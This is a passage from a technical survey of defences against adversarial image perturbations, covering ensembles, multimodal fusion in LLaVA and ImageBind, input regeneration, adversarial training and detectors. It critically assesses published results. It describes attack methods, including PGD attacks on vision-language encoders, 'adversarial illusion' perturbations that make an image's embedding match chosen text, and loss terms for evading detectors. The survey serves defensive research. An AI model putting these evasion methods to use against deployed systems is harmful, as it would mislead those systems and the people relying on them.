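| CLIP | 126.5 | 8.4 | 2.4 |
| FARE | 117.9 | 46.7 | 18.0 |
| AdvXL-G | 110.4 | 75.6 | 47.1 |
| AdvXL-G and CLIP | 125.9 | 10.9 | – |
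| AdvXL-G and FARE | 116.8 | 49.3 | 19.7 |
| AdvXL-G and AdvXL-H | 108.9 | 77.1 | 48.2 |

Each pair was about as robust as its weaker member. Adding CLIP to AdvXL-G restored the clean score but removed almost all of the robustness. Pairing two robust encoders did only slightly better than AdvXL-G alone, and on VQAv2 the pair scored 33.9% under the strongest attack, compared with 34.5% for AdvXL-G.

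The linear calculation for averaged scores gives a similar result when one member is much more sensitive than the other. Suppose two members have the same margin m and perpendicular gradients of lengths 10 and 1. Fooling the first alone takes a perturbation of 0.1m, and fooling the second alone takes m. The average of the two gradients has a length of √101/2, or about 5, so fooling the average takes about 0.2m. This is twice the perturbation needed to fool the more sensitive member alone, but 80% less than the robust member alone would require.

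LLaVA merges the encoders' features instead of averaging scores. Like the ordinary fusion models that Yang and colleagues attacked, it learns how to merge them from clean data, so it probably learns to rely on CLIP, which gives the best captions on clean images.

An ensemble can also be used only during training. In *MMT-ARD*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained one CLIP model to imitate two teachers, an ordinary CLIP and an adversarially trained one. They report that this raised robust accuracy on ImageNet from 45.0% to 49.3% at a budget of 1/255, but their table gives the starting figure as 49.0%. At 4/255, the new model did slightly worse than the baseline, with 12.9% against 13.8%. A ResNet-101 student gained more, rising from 20.4% to 27.3% at 1/255. They attacked the finished model with PGD, which is a suitable white-box attack because the teachers are not used at test time.

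### Multi-Shield

Multi-Shield keeps two models separate and requires them to agree. Villani, Maljkovic and colleagues (2025), in *Robust image classification with multi-modal large language models*, combined an ordinary image classifier with CLIP. If h(x, P_i) is the similarity between image x and the phrase for class i, and j is the class the classifier chose, the rejection score is

R(x) = max over i of h(x, P_i) − h(x, P_j).

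The system answers with the classifier's choice, j, if R is 0 and abstains if R is positive. Suppose CLIP gives "parrot" a similarity of 0.31 and "dog" 0.22. If the classifier also picks "parrot", R is 0 and the system answers. If an attack makes the classifier pick "dog", R is 0.31 − 0.22 = 0.09 and the system abstains. The rule has no threshold to tune because the system answers only when the classifier's choice is also CLIP's best match.

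The table gives selected results under AutoAttack at 8/255. Villani and colleagues count an abstention as an error on a clean image but as a success on an attacked one. Brackets show the share of attacked images on which the system abstained.

| Dataset and classifier | Clean, classifier alone | Clean, Multi-Shield | Attacked, classifier alone | Multi-Shield, attack on classifier only | Multi-Shield, attack on both |
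|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 94.8% | 92.7% | 0.0% | 91.8% (91.8%) | 20.4% (0.4%) |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | 88.7% | 87.0% | 66.8% | 93.3% (27.2%) | 69.6% (0.8%) |
| ImageNet, adversarially trained | 75.1% | 67.1% | 27.0% | 89.4% (63.5%) | 32.5% (2.8%) |
| Caltech-101, ResNet-50 | 97.2% | 90.5% | 0.3% | 97.1% (96.8%) | 71.3% (4.2%) |
| STL-10, vision transformer | 97.8% | 97.0% | 0.0% | 99.2% (99.2%) | 17.2% (0.1%) |

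When the attack ignored CLIP, Multi-Shield's high score of 91.8% with the ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier came entirely from abstentions, and the system gave no correct answers. Abstaining is useful if a person can take over, but an attacker who only wants to stop the system from working still succeeds.

The attack in the last column targeted both the classifier and CLIP. It searched for a perturbation that made the classifier wrong while keeping R at 0, so that CLIP predicted the same wrong class. Under this attack, abstentions almost disappeared on most datasets. For adversarially trained classifiers, Multi-Shield's advantage over the classifier alone shrank to about 3 points on CIFAR-10 and 6 points on ImageNet, and more than half of the ImageNet advantage came from abstentions. Multi-Shield also lowered clean accuracy on ImageNet by about 8 points.

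The gains look larger for ordinary classifiers, such as the 71.3% on Caltech-101, but these figures are probably too high. The attacks reduced the classifier's accuracy to almost zero, and attacks on CLIP alone reduced CLIP's accuracy to zero. Fooling both with one perturbation is harder, but He and colleagues made eleven networks output the same chosen wrong digit. AutoAttack was designed for single classifiers, so a better joint attack might lower these figures considerably.

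Villani and colleagues tried two ResNets and a vision transformer as the classifier on four datasets, and the combination with the transformer was the easiest to fool on all four. CLIP's image encoder is usually a vision transformer too, so the two models may have shared more weaknesses.

Even so, Multi-Shield was more robust than Deep Neural Rejection, an older rejection method that looks for inconsistencies between a network's layers. With the ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, Deep Neural Rejection scored 96.1% against an attack that wasn't designed to evade it and 0% against one that was.

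### Noise and regenerated images

Some defences change the image before it reaches the encoder. Malik and colleagues added random noise to the input images of LLaVA with an ordinary CLIP encoder. Even against an attack that used expectation over transformation, the noise raised LLaVA's scores from near zero to about the level achieved with robust encoders, with little loss on clean images.

Noise moved the features of attacked images back towards those of the clean originals, raising the cosine similarity between the two from 0.53 to 0.71. For the most robust version of LLaVA, the similarity was already about 0.95 without noise, so there was little room for improvement.

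The improvement does not extend to a fully adaptive white-box attacker, and Malik and colleagues recommend adding noise only when attackers don't know what happens to the image at test time. Their own attack may have averaged over too few noisy versions of the image or failed to match the real noise closely enough.

A related defence targets what Akbarian, Baninajjar and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Illusion*, describe as adversarial illusions. These attacks make unrelated modalities look aligned. The attacker picks a text, such as "a man in a prison cell", and uses PGD to find a small perturbation δ that maximises

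cos(f(x + δ), e),

where f is the image encoder and e is the embedding of the text. The picture looks the same to a person, but any system that relies on the shared space treats it as a picture of a man in a prison cell. The attacker doesn't need to know whether that system searches for images, writes captions or generates new pictures.

Akbarian and colleagues tested ready-made attacks of this kind on ImageBind. After an attack, the image's embedding had a similarity of 0.11 to its original embedding, down from 1, and a similarity of 0.72 to the chosen text. A second model then generated a new image from the embedding, and a classifier labelled it. Without an attack, the label matched the original image in 42% of cases.

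Their defence passes the attacked image through a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short random code and rebuilds it. This removes fine detail, including much of the perturbation. Because the code is random, each pass gives a slightly different image. The defence makes ten of these, runs the rest of the system on each, and takes a majority vote over the labels. These are the results on attacked images:

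| Defence | Original label | Attacker's label |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 62% |
| Left-right flip | 17% | 0% |
| JPEG compression | 25% | 0% |
| Random shift, rotation or scaling | 32% | 0% |
| One regenerated image | 22% | 0% |
| Vote over ten regenerated images | 43% | 0% |

The vote brought accuracy back to its normal level and reduced the attacker's success to zero. Flipping the image also reduced the attacker's success to zero, so these attacks were very fragile and stopping them says little about the strength of the defence. The vote seems to matter more than the autoencoder, since one regenerated image did worse than one randomly shifted, rotated or scaled image. A vote over ten images changed in that simpler way might have worked equally well, but Akbarian and colleagues compared their vote only with single altered images.

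The main test used attacks that existed before the defence, so it was not adaptive. In a second test, the attacker optimised the perturbation through the autoencoder for up to 3,000 steps. No attack reached the required similarity of 0.8, and most stayed below 0.19. Akbarian and colleagues attribute this partly to the autoencoder disrupting the gradient, which is a typical cause of gradient masking. They do not describe averaging the gradient over many random codes or attacking the vote, so a stronger attack could still succeed.

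They report that the autoencoder takes under 2% of the system's running time. That figure excludes most of the time the vote adds, because the vote requires running the rest of the system ten times. One run took about 18 seconds, so ten would take about three minutes unless they ran in parallel.

### Training encoders to stay aligned

Instead of cleaning each image, a developer can train the encoders so that perturbations move embeddings less. In *RLBind*, Lu (2025) did this for LanguageBind in two stages. The first stage uses FARE's method. It searches for the perturbation that moves an input's embedding furthest from where the original encoder placed it, then trains the encoder to reduce that distance. The second stage trains the encoder to classify both clean and attacked inputs correctly, and adds the penalty

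(1/C) · Σ (s_c(clean) − s_c(attacked))²,

where C is the number of classes and s_c is the similarity between the input and the text for class c. An attack that made a dog look more like a cat would increase the penalty even if "dog" remained the best match.

The table compares the original LanguageBind with the version of RLBind trained at 4/255. The attacks used AutoAttack's version of PGD at the same budget.

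| Modality | LanguageBind, clean | LanguageBind, attacked | RLBind, clean | RLBind, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 74.1% | 2.8% | 77.4% | 33.0% |
| Video | 42.7% | 0.1% | 51.6% | 32.6% |
| Sound | 94.8% | 14.3% | 92.5% | 18.0% |
| Thermal images | 81.7% | 21.2% | 85.0% | 85.0% |

RLBind clearly improved robustness for images and video, but hardly at all for sound. The thermal result is suspicious because accuracy was exactly the same with and without an attack. A version trained at 2/255 scored 90.0% in every thermal test. The thermal scores are consistent with a test of only 20 images. Lu tested the final models on about ten examples per class but the first-stage models on the full test sets, so part of the gain from the second stage may come from the choice of examples.

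Most of RLBind's robustness comes from adversarial training, and the alignment penalty adds little. For images, training on attacked inputs without the penalty gave 49.5% at a budget of 2/255 and 32.6% at 4/255. Adding the penalty raised these figures to 51.6% and 33.0%.

The attacks were white-box, and RLBind adds no random step or voting rule that would need a special attack, but the full AutoAttack would have been a stronger test. Lu tested each modality alone, so the results do not show whether a robot that combined images with sound or thermal data would be harder to fool than one that used only images.

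## Comparison with adversarial training and detection

Most of the ensembles and multimodal models that stayed accurate under white-box attacks contained adversarially trained parts. A single adversarially trained network is therefore the baseline a redundant system has to beat. Detectors are the other natural comparison, because many redundant systems treat disagreement between their parts as a sign of attack.

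### One step of adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for weights W that make the average loss on clean images small. Adversarial training uses the loss on the worst perturbation of each image instead:

min over W of E[max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_W(x + δ), y)].

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem. Nobody can solve it exactly for a deep network, so training approximates it with PGD. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) used typical settings for CIFAR-10. In each training step, the program takes a batch of images, moves each one to a random point within the budget of 8/255, and runs ten steps of PGD against the current weights. It then works on the outer minimum, the defender's problem, by adjusting the weights slightly to lower the loss on the perturbed images. The next batch needs new perturbations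 because the weights have changed.

A linear classifier with two inputs shows the effect of adversarial training. Suppose the inputs are 0.5 and 0.02, the weights are 2 and 5, and a positive score is correct. The clean score is 1.10. If an attacker can change each input by up to 0.03, the worst perturbation lowers both by that amount and reduces the score by 0.03 × (2 + 5) = 0.21, to 0.89. Raising the second weight by 1 would add 0.02 to the clean score but take 0.01 off the worst-case score. Ordinary training therefore increases that weight, while adversarial training reduces it. Ilyas and colleagues call an input like the second one a useful but non-robust feature.

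The ten attack steps make each training step about nine times as expensive as an ordinary one.

### From 46% to 75% on CIFAR-10

In 2017, the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had 46% accuracy at 8/255 against their strongest white-box attack. By 2023, the best model on RobustBench had 71.07% accuracy under AutoAttack. Three later papers improved on this. Bartoldson and colleagues trained a larger network on 500 million samples, mostly synthetic images. Wu, Song and colleagues replaced the usual convolutional network with a vision transformer (*Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*). Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues modified the network of Bartoldson and colleagues after training (*MeanSparse*, 2024). All figures below are for AutoAttack at 8/255.

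| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Best on RobustBench in 2023 | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| Wu, Song and colleagues | 95.76% | 74.97% |
| Amini and colleagues | 93.63% | 75.28% |

The highest figure, from MeanSparse, is the least certain. MeanSparse records the mean and standard deviation of each channel inside the network, then replaces every value within a small window around the mean with the mean. If a channel has a mean of 2.0 and the window extends 0.1 either way, any value between 1.9 and 2.1 becomes 2.0. This removes small variations that an attacker could exploit, but it also makes the gradient zero inside the window. Amini and colleagues acknowledge that the method masks gradients. They report that it also helped against attacks that don't use gradients, and that an adaptive attack lowered robust accuracy only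 slightly. Even so, its lead of 0.3 percentage points over the vision transformer is too small to be convincing.

Synthetic data made much of this progress possible. Wu, Song and colleagues trained a smaller transformer in a shorter run and measured 56.9% accuracy under 40 steps of PGD when they used only the original CIFAR-10 images. Accuracy rose to 73.8% when they used nine generated images for every original one. In *Rethinking RobustBench*, Pan, Tang and colleagues ask whether generated images resemble the test images so closely that they inflate these scores. If so, some of the improvement since 2021 would not carry over to new images.

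### ImageNet

On ImageNet at 4/255, MeanSparse raised the best RobustBench result from 59.56% to 62.12%. That was still the best result when *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared RobustBench models with ordinary classifiers. The newest entries on the leaderboard were then from 2024.

Larger models had already done better in other work. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, trained a transformer with a billion parameters on more than a billion captioned web images and reached 71.0% under AutoAttack at 4/255. To reduce computation, they did most of the training on small images with weak attacks, then finished with a short stage on full-size images with stronger attacks. Malik and colleagues later used robust encoders from this project in LLaVA. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*, reported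 71.54% under AutoAttack, which is the best ImageNet result so far if the perturbation budgets match.

### How far scaling can go

Bartoldson and colleagues wanted to know whether more computing power would solve the CIFAR-10 problem. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million synthetic images of varying quality, then fitted the loss to

A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants. Larger networks shrink the first term and more data shrinks the second, but E remains however large both become. In the full version, E and B also depend on how realistic the synthetic images are.

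The fit showed that earlier researchers had used networks too large for the amount of data. With the same training budget as the previous record holder, a network with 79 million parameters instead of 267 million reached 71.59%, about one point higher, and took less than a third of the compute to run.

The same formula predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%, even with unlimited computing power and perfect synthetic images. Getting close to that limit would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 modern processors. The study's best network needed a little over 10²¹ operations. Such a long extrapolation is uncertain and assumes that training methods stay the same. *The Impact of Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* also found diminishing returns across 36 vision models, where robustness grew only with the logarithm of data and model size. Its tests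 used noise, masks, image corruptions and changes of style, not gradient-based attacks.

### Images that people also misclassify

To find out why accuracy might level off, Bartoldson and colleagues looked at the 2,629 attacked test images that their best network misclassified. Three team members and GPT-4 labelled them. The people were right on about 64% of these images on average, which was 25% lower than on the clean versions. Assuming they would have labelled the other 7,371 images correctly, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted limit.

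The researchers judged 727 of the images invalid because they no longer clearly showed the labelled object. In 39% of these, the network chose the same wrong class as most of the people, so the perturbation had in effect changed the image to show something else. Leaving out the invalid images raised the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimated accuracy of people from 90.46% to 96.46%.

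Three raters from the research team are a small and unrepresentative sample, and the human estimate is generous because nobody designed an attack against people. The study is still better evidence than Fort's lecture that small perturbations can change what people see, because it covers every image the network got wrong and compares each one with its clean version. In the study, about 7% of the test images became invalid, whereas Fort's argument would need around 34% on CIFAR-100. The datasets and models differ, but probably not enough to explain the gap.

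*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) compared adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers with people and concluded that a network can resist perturbations and still categorize images differently from people.

### Lower clean accuracy and other kinds of perturbation

Papers on adversarial training usually report accuracy on clean (unattacked) images but seldom compare it with an ordinary network's. Bunzel made this comparison for 186 models. On CIFAR-10, the ten most robust models averaged 93.65% on clean images, while the best ordinary classifier scored 99.5%, so the robust models made almost 13 times as many mistakes. On ImageNet, the ten most robust averaged 77.9%, compared with 91.0% for the best ordinary model.

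Part of this gap comes from differences in architecture. Bunzel compared each robust model with an ordinary one of the same or a similar architecture and found an average loss of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 figure is approximate because some of the paired architectures were similar, not identical.

Robustness also depends on the norm used in training. Scionis and colleagues tested models under several norms, including ℓ1, the sum of the absolute changes to all the values, which allows a large change to a few pixels. One CIFAR-10 network trained for ℓ∞ kept 66.7% accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 but only 7.8% at an ℓ1 budget of 12. A network trained for three norms at once did better under ℓ1, at 40.3%, but its ℓ∞ accuracy was only 36.0%. Larger models may reduce this trade-off. Wang and colleagues trained a billion-parameter model only for ℓ∞, and it still kept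 70.4% accuracy under an ℓ2 attack and 46.7% under an ℓ1 attack.

### Several networks in training, one in use

A defender can use several networks during training and deploy only one. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2018) introduced this idea in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*. One-step attacks take little compute, but a network that trains only on its own one-step perturbations may learn to mask its gradient. Training with several networks addresses this problem.

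Perturbations from other, fixed networks avoid this problem because the network in training can't influence them. If δ_j is a perturbation computed on fixed network j, the method minimises

E[L(f_W(x + δ_j), y)],

with j changing from batch to batch. It mixes these images with clean ones and with one-step attacks on the network itself. The result is a single network that costs no more to run than any other. DVERGE also trains networks on one another's perturbations, but it needs all of them at test time.

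The fixed networks supply transferred perturbations, so the method mainly protects against transfer attacks. It does not approximate the worst perturbation for the current weights, which the min-max objective requires. Amini and colleagues group it with other one-step methods, which they say need less computation than PGD training but cannot generalise to more complex attacks.

### How detectors work and how attackers evade them

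A detector tests whether the classifier's answer is reliable, without changing that answer. It computes a score A(x) for how unusual the input looks and rejects the input if the score exceeds a threshold. The designer normally sets the threshold on clean data, for example so that the detector rejects 5% of clean images. The score might be the classifier's uncertainty, the distance between its internal activations and those for normal images, or the output of a second network trained on attacked images.

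An attacker who knows the score can include it in the attack. To make the classifier choose class r without setting off the alarm, the attacker minimises

L(f(x + δ), r) + λ · A(x + δ),

where λ sets the weight given to avoiding detection. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner used losses designed for each detector in this way and bypassed all ten of the methods they examined. Some of those detectors had looked good on MNIST but worked poorly on CIFAR-10 even before the attacker tried to evade them.

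The same thing happens with simple detectors today. *Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) attacked four of them on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and between 98% and 100% of the attacks succeeded. The attacks also made the altered images look more normal to the detectors than clean ones. An attacked image received a higher suspicion score than a clean one in only 0.6% to 3.0% of comparisons, while guessing would give 50%.

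### Why robust detection is nearly as hard as robust classification

Tramèr (2022) gave a general reason for these failures in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) as Hard as Classifying Them*. A detector robust at distance ε can be turned into a classifier robust at distance ε/2.

Suppose a system accepts a clean image x and labels it correctly. For every image within ε of x, it either gives the same label or rejects the image. An attacker changes x by at most ε/2 to produce z. The new classifier searches all images within ε/2 of z for one that the system accepts, and returns the system's label for that image. The search always succeeds, because the system accepts x and x is within ε/2 of z. Any accepted image it finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x, so its label is correct.

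The new classifier is far too slow to run. For a CIFAR-10 image and a search distance of 4/255, each of the 3,072 colour values has up to nine possible settings, which gives about 10²⁹³¹ images to search. The theorem is still useful for checking claims about detectors. A detector that protected 90% of CIFAR-10 images at 16/255 would imply a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 8/255, whereas the best known networks reach about 75% at that distance. Tramèr found that most of the published detectors he examined implied classifiers far more robust than the state of the art, which casts doubt on their reported results. Because the classifier is so slow, the theorem doesn't rule out a fast detector for a problem that has no fast robust classifier.

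An ensemble that answers only when its members agree is a detector in this sense. So if all its members see the same pixels, using their disagreement to detect adversarial inputs is not an easy way to avoid the problem of robust classification.

Detecting an attack can be much easier than finding the right answer when the attacker controls only one of several separate sensors. The theorem works for any ordinary measure of distance, including the number of sensors that an attacker controls. A system that detects interference with any two sensors therefore implies a classifier that withstands interference with one. But a system that detects interference with only one sensor implies only a classifier that works when no sensor is attacked, because half of one sensor rounds down to zero. Error-correcting codes have the same gap, since two copies of a message reveal an error in one of them but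 correcting it takes three. Detection still depends on each sensor providing enough information to contradict a false reading from another.

### A verifier trained against its own attackers

Vashagh and Razavi-Far also built their own detector. It consists of an ordinary classifier and a second network, the verifier, which starts as a copy of the classifier. If the verifier assigns probability p to the class that the classifier predicts, the score is 1 − p. For example, if the classifier predicts "dog" and the verifier assigns that class a probability of 0.10, the score is 0.90. The system then rejects the image if the threshold for dogs is below 0.90. The design is similar to Multi-Shield but uses a specially trained network instead of CLIP.

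The verifier learns to give the original labels to images that fool the classifier, confuse the verifier and imitate the "activation signature" of the target class. A signature is a set of up to 256 internal values that distinguish real members of a class from attacked images misclassified as members. The signatures are needed only during training.

The researchers tested the system by attacking both networks together, using 80 steps of PGD, a similar attack with adaptive step sizes, and a version that started from images produced by AutoAttack. The three attacks gave almost identical results, but they are closely related, so this is weaker support than three independent tests would give. A fourth attack used an ℓ2 budget of 3.0. The table shows the share of successful attacks on the classifier that the detector failed to reject. The last column gives the best of the four simple detectors,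 each under an attack designed for it.

| Dataset | Verifier, PGD at 8/255 | Verifier, ℓ2 attack | Best simple detector, PGD at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 57.2% | 95.6% | 98.0% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 56.9% | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| STL-10 (larger photographs) | 51.3% | 37.6% | 99.7% |

The differences in the ℓ2 column probably reflect image size. Changing every value of a 32-by-32 image by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 norm of at most 1.74, so a budget of 3.0 allows much larger perturbations than those used to train the verifier. For a 96-by-96 image, the original size in STL-10, the maximum is 5.2, so a budget of 3.0 is comparatively small.

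Adversarial training accounts for nearly all of the verifier's advantage. In a separate comparison on CIFAR-10, removing it raised the share of attacks that got through from 53.8% to 99.8%. The signatures made detection worse. When Vashagh and Razavi-Far left them out, the share of attacks that got through fell from 57.2% to 51.1%, although the verifier became less accurate on clean images.

As a defence, the system is no better than a modest robust classifier. The original classifier is right on about 93% of clean CIFAR-10 images, and the verifier stops about 43% of the attacks, so the system avoids a wrong answer on roughly 40% of images under attack. Dbouk and Shanbhag's single adversarially trained ResNet-20, a smaller network, kept 45.7% accuracy under PGD at the same budget, and it classified those images correctly instead of rejecting them. The attacks differed, but the verifier's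 test was easier because each attack had to produce one preselected wrong class.

### False alarms when attacks are rare

A detector that performs well on a test set with equal numbers of clean and attacked images can still be impractical. Suppose a system receives a million inputs, of which 100 are attacks, and its detector wrongly flags 1% of clean inputs. This produces 9,999 false alarms. Even if the detector catches every attack, only about one alarm in 100 is real.

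Real detectors do worse. With the threshold set for a false-alarm rate of 1%, the verifier caught 21.5% of the PGD attacks on CIFAR-10. At that rate, it would catch about 22 of the 100 attacks, and about one in 465 alarms would be real. Allowing 5% false alarms would catch about 17 more attacks but add 40,000 false alarms. Even a detector that caught every attack would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.01% for half of its alarms to be real.

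Flagging inputs on which two networks disagree can produce even more false alarms. An ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier with 99.5% clean accuracy and a robust one with 93.6% must disagree on at least 5.9% of clean images, or 59,000 in a million. Nearly all of these false alarms occur because the robust network misclassifies the image.

The acceptable false-alarm rate depends on what an alarm does. If it sends the input to a slower system that uses 100 times as much computation, a false-alarm rate of 1% roughly doubles the total computation. If it makes a car brake or sends the input to a person for review, the same rate is probably too high.

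### The approaches side by side

The table lists one of the strongest published results for each approach, but they come from different tests, so most can't be ranked against one another.

| Approach | What it assumes | Strong result | Cost in training | Cost in use | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of networks | No allowed perturbation misleads most members | 59.8% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, for a vote of three adversarially trained networks | One training run per member | One run per member | One perturbation misleads most members |
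| Several modalities or views | The attacker can't alter most inputs consistently | At least 85% average precision for cars, with PGD on one of three inputs | Attacks on each input during training | Extra sensors and computation | The altered input overrides the others, or one object fools every sensor |
| Adversarial training | Attacks resemble those in training | 74.97% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 under AutoAttack | About nine times the computation per step, plus much more data | More mistakes on clean inputs | A larger perturbation or a different norm |
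| Detection | Attacked inputs look unusual even when the attacker tries to hide them | About 43% of attacks stopped on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 | A second, adversarially trained network | A second run and false alarms | The attack also evades the detector |
| Certification | The perturbation stays within the certified radius | Proof for 49% of ImageNet images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 | Training on noisy images | Often thousands of runs per image | The radius is too small, or the attack uses another norm |

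The ensemble and adversarial training results are for the same dataset and budget, and both were measured with AutoAttack or an extension of it. The gap of 15 points mostly reflects larger networks and synthetic data, so it does not show that voting is useless. Comparisons within a single study are more informative. Yang and colleagues found that adversarial training protected ensembles far better than DVERGE did, and Devvrit and colleagues found that voting added only a few points to networks that were already adversarially trained.

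### What combinations add

Each row of the next table compares a system before and after something was added to it, with the same dataset and budget. The attack is also the same unless the addition required a new one.

| Starting point | Addition | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained network | Vote with two others | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.9% | 57.3% |
| Adversarially trained network | Agreement with CLIP, or abstain | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 66.8% | 69.6% |
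| Adversarially trained network | MeanSparse | ImageNet, 4/255 | 59.6% | 62.1% |
| Robust image encoder in LLaVA | A second robust encoder | COCO caption score, 8/255 | 47.1 | 48.2 |
| Ordinary three-input fusion | Odd-one-out network and adversarial training | Cars, attack on the camera | 14.3% | 85.1% |

The first four additions work on pixels the attacker has already altered and bring small gains. The driving model gained far more because the attacker could not alter its other two inputs.

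Combining a robust classifier with an ordinary one can also recover some of the clean accuracy lost through adversarial training. MixedNUTS, which does this, had the highest clean accuracy among the CIFAR-10 models that Bunzel compared for ℓ∞ attacks. It was 4.3 points less accurate on clean images than the best ordinary model, compared with 12 points for the average robust model. The rule for combining the two has to prevent the fragile network from overriding the robust one under attack, as ordinary CLIP did when paired with a robust encoder in LLaVA.
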